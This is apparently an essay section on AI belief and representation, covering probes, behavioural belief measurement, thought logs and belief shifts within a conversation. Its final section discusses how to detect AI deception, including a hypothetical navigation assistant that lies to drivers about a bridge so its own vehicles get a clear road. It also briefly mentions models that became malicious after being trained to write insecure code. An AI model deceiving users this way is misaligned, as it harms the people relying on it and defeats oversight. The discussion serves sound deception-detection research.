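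Chen and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023. They shifted the internal states of two language models away from the values that fitted a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Shifting the states towards those values improved their answers only slightly. But Williams points out that the experiment did not include the rival correspondence with patterns in text. The models had also learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have asked whether the answers became less probable rather than whether they became false.

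The taxi model is in the octopus's position, since it has only ever received tokens. Its map could be about Manhattan or only about which strings of tokens can occur. If the city closed a street, the map would be out of date on the first reading but still correct on the second. The model's training can't settle which reading is right, because the routes matched the researchers' street map exactly. But the model's position errors are errors on either reading. The starting point and the moves so far determine one intersection, whether that is a place in New York or a point in a network of possible strings, and the model's estimate is a different one. So the model can get its position wrong even though its lack of contact with streets leaves it unclear what its map is about.

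### Correctness as a social practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues instead that correctness exists only within human practices, so no discovery about a network's internal states could show that it is right or wrong about anything. The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, and Robert Brandom, who thinks that to make a claim is to take on a commitment. Others can challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible. A language model produces sentences that people can treat as claims, but the model takes on no commitment. People decide whether its sentences are correct and answer for the consequences.

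On this view, a more capable model would not be closer to having commitments, because making a commitment is a matter of one's position among others who can hold one to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, but rules out inferring it from anything the system can do.

This may well be right about assertion. A person who gives a stranger directions vouches for them, and nothing like that happens with the taxi model. But a street plan left in a drawer can show a bridge in the wrong place even when no one is answerable for it. Fenoglio could reply that the plan is wrong only because people make and read plans according to shared rules. That is true of paper plans, but the taxi model's position estimate is harder to explain that way, because nobody chose what its signatures would stand for. Beckmann and colleagues had to discover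 it, and the signatures were already influencing the model's moves before that.

People chose the training routes and decided that predicting them would count as success, so human purposes help determine what the model's states are for. But a guide dog also learns its task from people. If the dog takes its owner to the wrong door, its trainers' purposes help explain why that door is wrong, but not why the dog went there. And if all correctness came from social practice, neither a rat's map of where the food is nor a network's map could be wrong. It is consistent to accept that conclusion for both rats and the taxi model, but anyone who thinks the rat in the empty passage has made a mistake needs a different reason for denying that the taxi model ever makes one.

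## When an AI system can be said to believe something

The taxi model's map can place the taxi at the wrong intersection, but that doesn't settle whether the model believes the taxi is there. The position estimate is a list of 1,600 numbers, not a sentence that the model could accept or reject. A language model does produce sentences, so Davidson's argument that believers need language counts less against it than against a rat. But it may write "the station is closed" in a story or a translation as well as in answer to a question, so writing a sentence doesn't by itself show that the model believes it.

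Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both what a language model represents internally and how it is disposed to act. To judge whether a system has beliefs, we could look inside it for a state that works as a belief does, or see whether assuming it has beliefs lets us predict its behaviour, whatever happens inside it.

### Looking inside

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work poorly on language models. To learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can offer them a dollar if their choice comes true. A language model can't collect the dollar, and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism by which the model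 tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to write. They think such a tag is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the tag is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: the tags are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and cover combinations such as "A and B".
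- Uniformity: researchers can read the tag in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on the tag in deciding what to write, so changing the tag changes the output in a suitable way.

Researchers usually read such a tag with a probe, which they fit to statements already known to be true or false. Among these statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so a probe could track any of these properties and get a perfect score. On disputed questions, which are often the ones we want to ask about, a statement can have some of these properties without the others.

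In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. A probe that tracked only whether "Paris" is associated with "capital of France" would fail in this way, because the association is equally strong in both sentences.

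Coherence alone is not enough either, because the statements true in some other possible world are as consistent with one another as those true in ours. A probe could therefore be coherent and track the wrong world. Testing whether the model uses the property helps, because a property that merely coincides with truth need not affect the model's answers. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the tag.

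### What the conditions would ask of a map

These conditions apply to sentences, though Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers should also study how a model itself represents possibilities. Applying them to other kinds of state means changing them. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, tried this with language models' representations of emotions. Use was the best supported condition, because changing the representations changed the models' behaviour. But accuracy had no direct equivalent, since fear can be appropriate or inappropriate but is not a description of anything. Maps are an easier case because we can compare them with places:

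| Condition | What a map would need |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its markers are close enough to where things are |
| Coherence | Its distances and directions fit together in one space |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read every region of it in the same way |
| Use | Moving a marker changes the system's routes to match |

The distances a system represents are coherent only if they could all fit on one map. If it represents the straight-line distances between three towns as 3, 4 and 8 kilometres, no flat map could show them, because the two shorter distances add up to less than the longest. A system that took all its distances from one map could not make this mistake, so finding it would suggest that the system stores the distances separately.

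The taxi model does well on these versions of the conditions, since its position estimate is usually right, changing the estimate redirects the taxi, and one formula predicts where most of the streets lead. But the model would fail the original conditions, because its map covers only one subject and a basic map can't combine two possibilities with "or".

How much this matters depends on why we want to talk about beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want a way to monitor what a model thinks about any subject, and a map of Manhattan can't provide that. But if we want to know whether the taxi model acts on information about its surroundings, requiring its map to express "or" would exclude maps simply because they aren't sentences. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, so the taxi model's map seems to be like a belief in some respects, especially in how the model uses it, and unlike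 one in how little it can express.

### Looking at behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. It doesn't require the system to have a map or an internal tag for truth.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work for nine language models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it judged whether a certain player was a werewolf after reading the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify secret werewolves among them. In the third, it judged which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

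For every case, the researchers asked for 16 responses in separate prompts. Three were reports of how likely something was, such as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient had the disease. Smolin and Wilder supposed that all 16 responses depended on one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. Reported probabilities should scatter around *z*. The probability of taking an action *a*, such as accepting the bet, should follow

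logit Pr(*a* | *z*) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *β* is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is as likely to act as not when *z* reaches a threshold set by *α* and *β*, and a larger *β* makes the switch sharper.

Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability of disease is more than a third. If the model's threshold is a third and *β* is 4, it will accept the bet 94 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5, and 6 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, and we can predict what the model will do from its belief much less reliably.

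Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third. A single reported probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other responses together.

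Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet than when the description focused on the consequences of a mistake, although the stakes were equivalent. This could be caution about betting, which people show too. Smolin and Wilder don't think it rules out beliefs, and suggest that such a model may have a degree of belief that it doesn't reliably convert into probabilities.

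The results show that it is useful to describe the strongest models as having beliefs in these domains. Interpretationists and their critics disagree about whether that usefulness is enough for the models to have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with whatever threshold a doctor typed in would fit the formula perfectly. An interpretationist could accept that the spreadsheet has a very simple belief, or reply that it handles only one question while the language models handled three very different ones. Someone who thinks beliefs must be internal representations would ask what in a language model corresponds to *z*.

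### From one number to a map

The formula also covers only questions with two possible answers. A patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, so one number can express the model's estimate. A map contains answers to many questions, and it is a map because of how those answers are related.

An interpretationist could extend the approach by treating the positions of places as the hidden numbers. Suppose we ask a model for the straight-line distance between every pair of 20 towns in a small, flat region, which gives 190 answers. If the answers all come from one flat map, 37 numbers determine them. The 20 towns have 40 coordinates, and we subtract three because sliding or turning the whole map changes no distance. We could infer the towns' positions from some of the answers and see how well those positions predict the rest.

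Correct answers would be weak evidence that the model has a map, because a model that had memorised all 190 distances between the 20 towns separately would also give them. Mistakes would be better evidence. If the model's map puts one town 10 kilometres too far east, that single shift should explain the errors in all 19 distances from that town. Finding this pattern would be evidence of a map based on behaviour alone, though it wouldn't show where in the network the map was. If the 19 errors have no such pattern, the model probably has separate records.

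### Chalmers's thought log

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, wants to use facts about a system's internal workings to find out what it believes and wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. We also need to know its attitude to what it represents, because believing that an earthquake has happened is different from wanting one.

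David Chalmers proposes a thought log, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. So far, researchers can produce only small pieces of such a log. They have used probes to read the position of every piece on the board from the internal state of a network trained on Othello. When they changed the colour of a piece in that state, the network's moves changed to match. But each probe detects only what researchers have decided in advance to look for, and they need to know the right answers to train it.

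Chalmers counts a mouse's map of places as a "generalized propositional attitude". Its content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure, and he thinks such content can be true or false. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active now from those a network could call on. The network encodes the first kind in its current activity and the second in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The taxi model's position estimate would be active, while its knowledge of the streets is mostly in its weights.

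A log made of sentences would still miss some of what matters about a map. It could record every Othello board completely, with one line for each of the 64 squares, or list all 190 distances between 20 towns. But as Camp pointed out, moving a town's marker on a map corrects all its distances at once, whereas separate records have to be corrected one by one. Suppose a system with a map and a system with separate records both learn that a town is further east than they had it. Their logs could be the same before the discovery and different afterwards, and neither log would show that the difference came from how each system stores the distances.

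Lines in a log that are simply true or false also don't show how far a marker is from its correct position. Chalmers allows new notation for content that our sentences can't express, and a record of the mechanisms behind each attitude. So a log could include a drawing of the map, the size of its errors and a note of which entries change together. It would no longer consist only of propositions in the ordinary sense, but it would still show what the system represents and what it wants.

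### Whose belief is it?

A popular language model holds many conversations at once and may say different things in each. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the thing that has the beliefs:

- the trained model, which all its conversations share;
- the hardware that runs it;
- the model as it runs in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance;
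- the whole conversation, even if a different model takes over part of the way through;
- a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, either within one conversation or across many.

The hardware is unlikely to be what holds an AI system's beliefs, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours something tied to the conversation's memory. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it really does.

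Beckmann and Butlin argue that when the model changes, the mind-like states change too. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered it towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not this internal plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin think this favours the virtual instance over the whole conversation. They also take personas seriously, because researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models became malicious on unrelated subjects too, as if they had adopted a different character.

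Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs vary between runs of the same model. They had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, then asked for five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. Yet answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers given after another. So runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but a single run can arrive at a different one.

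Whether a belief belongs to the trained taxi model or to a single ride depends on which part of the map we mean. Every ride uses the same weights, so if there is a belief about where a street leads, it is natural to attribute it to the trained model. The estimate of the taxi's current position belongs to a single ride, so two rides can put the taxi in different places without contradiction, just as two people with copies of the same street plan can be in different parts of town.

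### Beliefs that change with the conversation

Language models' apparent beliefs can also change within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to separate true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe classified false answers as true and true ones as false. It had apparently been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

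They then fitted a probe that also worked on opposite day. Its classifications still reversed on some questions when they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start of the conversation, the probe classified "no" as the factual answer to whether the model had subjective experiences, based on the model's internal state. By the end, it classified "yes" as factual. Its classifications for basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, hardly changed. A science fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

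A similar problem arises with rats. Place cells can change what they respond to when a rat enters a new room, so a decoder fitted in the old room may fail even if the rat knows where it is. But a wholesale change of code can't explain the results from Gemma, because the same probe kept working for the science questions. Either the model had changed its view of the topic, or the probe was tracking what the current character would say. With a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the representations swung back and forth. This fits better with the idea that the representation depends on whose part the model is playing than with the idea of one believer repeatedly changing its mind.

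*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says it believes, or in what it does, after it takes in more context. Such shifts are easy to measure, but the definition doesn't distinguish between learning from a reliable document and playing along with a story. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer depends on the prompt may have no stable belief about the question, and compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

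### Judging whether a system deceives

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. It strategically deceives its owner only if it whines in order to give the owner a false belief.

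Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception by AI systems to test a detector on. A common way to get examples is to find out what a model believes in one conversation and catch it saying the opposite in another. This assumes that the model holds the same belief in both conversations. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

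A language model's goals are also harder to guess than an animal's. If a hungry rat runs down a passage, we can work out where it expects food because we know it wants to eat. If a model gives a false answer, it may be mistaken, playing a part, following an instruction or trying to mislead, so we may be unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

Suppose a navigation assistant tells a driver that a bridge is open when it is closed. If its map shows the bridge as open, the map's layout is out of date. If its map shows the bridge as closed but it has mistaken which bridge the driver is approaching, its position estimate is wrong. It is not lying in either case. But if its map and position estimate are both right, and it sends its own vehicles along another road and tells the driver the bridge is open so that road stays clear, it is deceiving the driver. We can make these distinctions without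 first settling whether a map is a belief in the full sense, but we need to know what the map shows, whether the system uses it, and why the system said what it did.

Behaviour alone may not reveal this. A careful deceiver could say that the bridge is open and recommend betting that it is, so an observer using Smolin and Wilder's method would infer that it believed what it said. Researchers with access to its internal state could change the bridge on its map from closed to open. If the system then started sending its own vehicles over the bridge, but told drivers the same thing as before, its routes would depend on the map but its statements would not. That would be good evidence that it had been saying something that contradicted its map, though a system playing a part in a story might respond in the same way.
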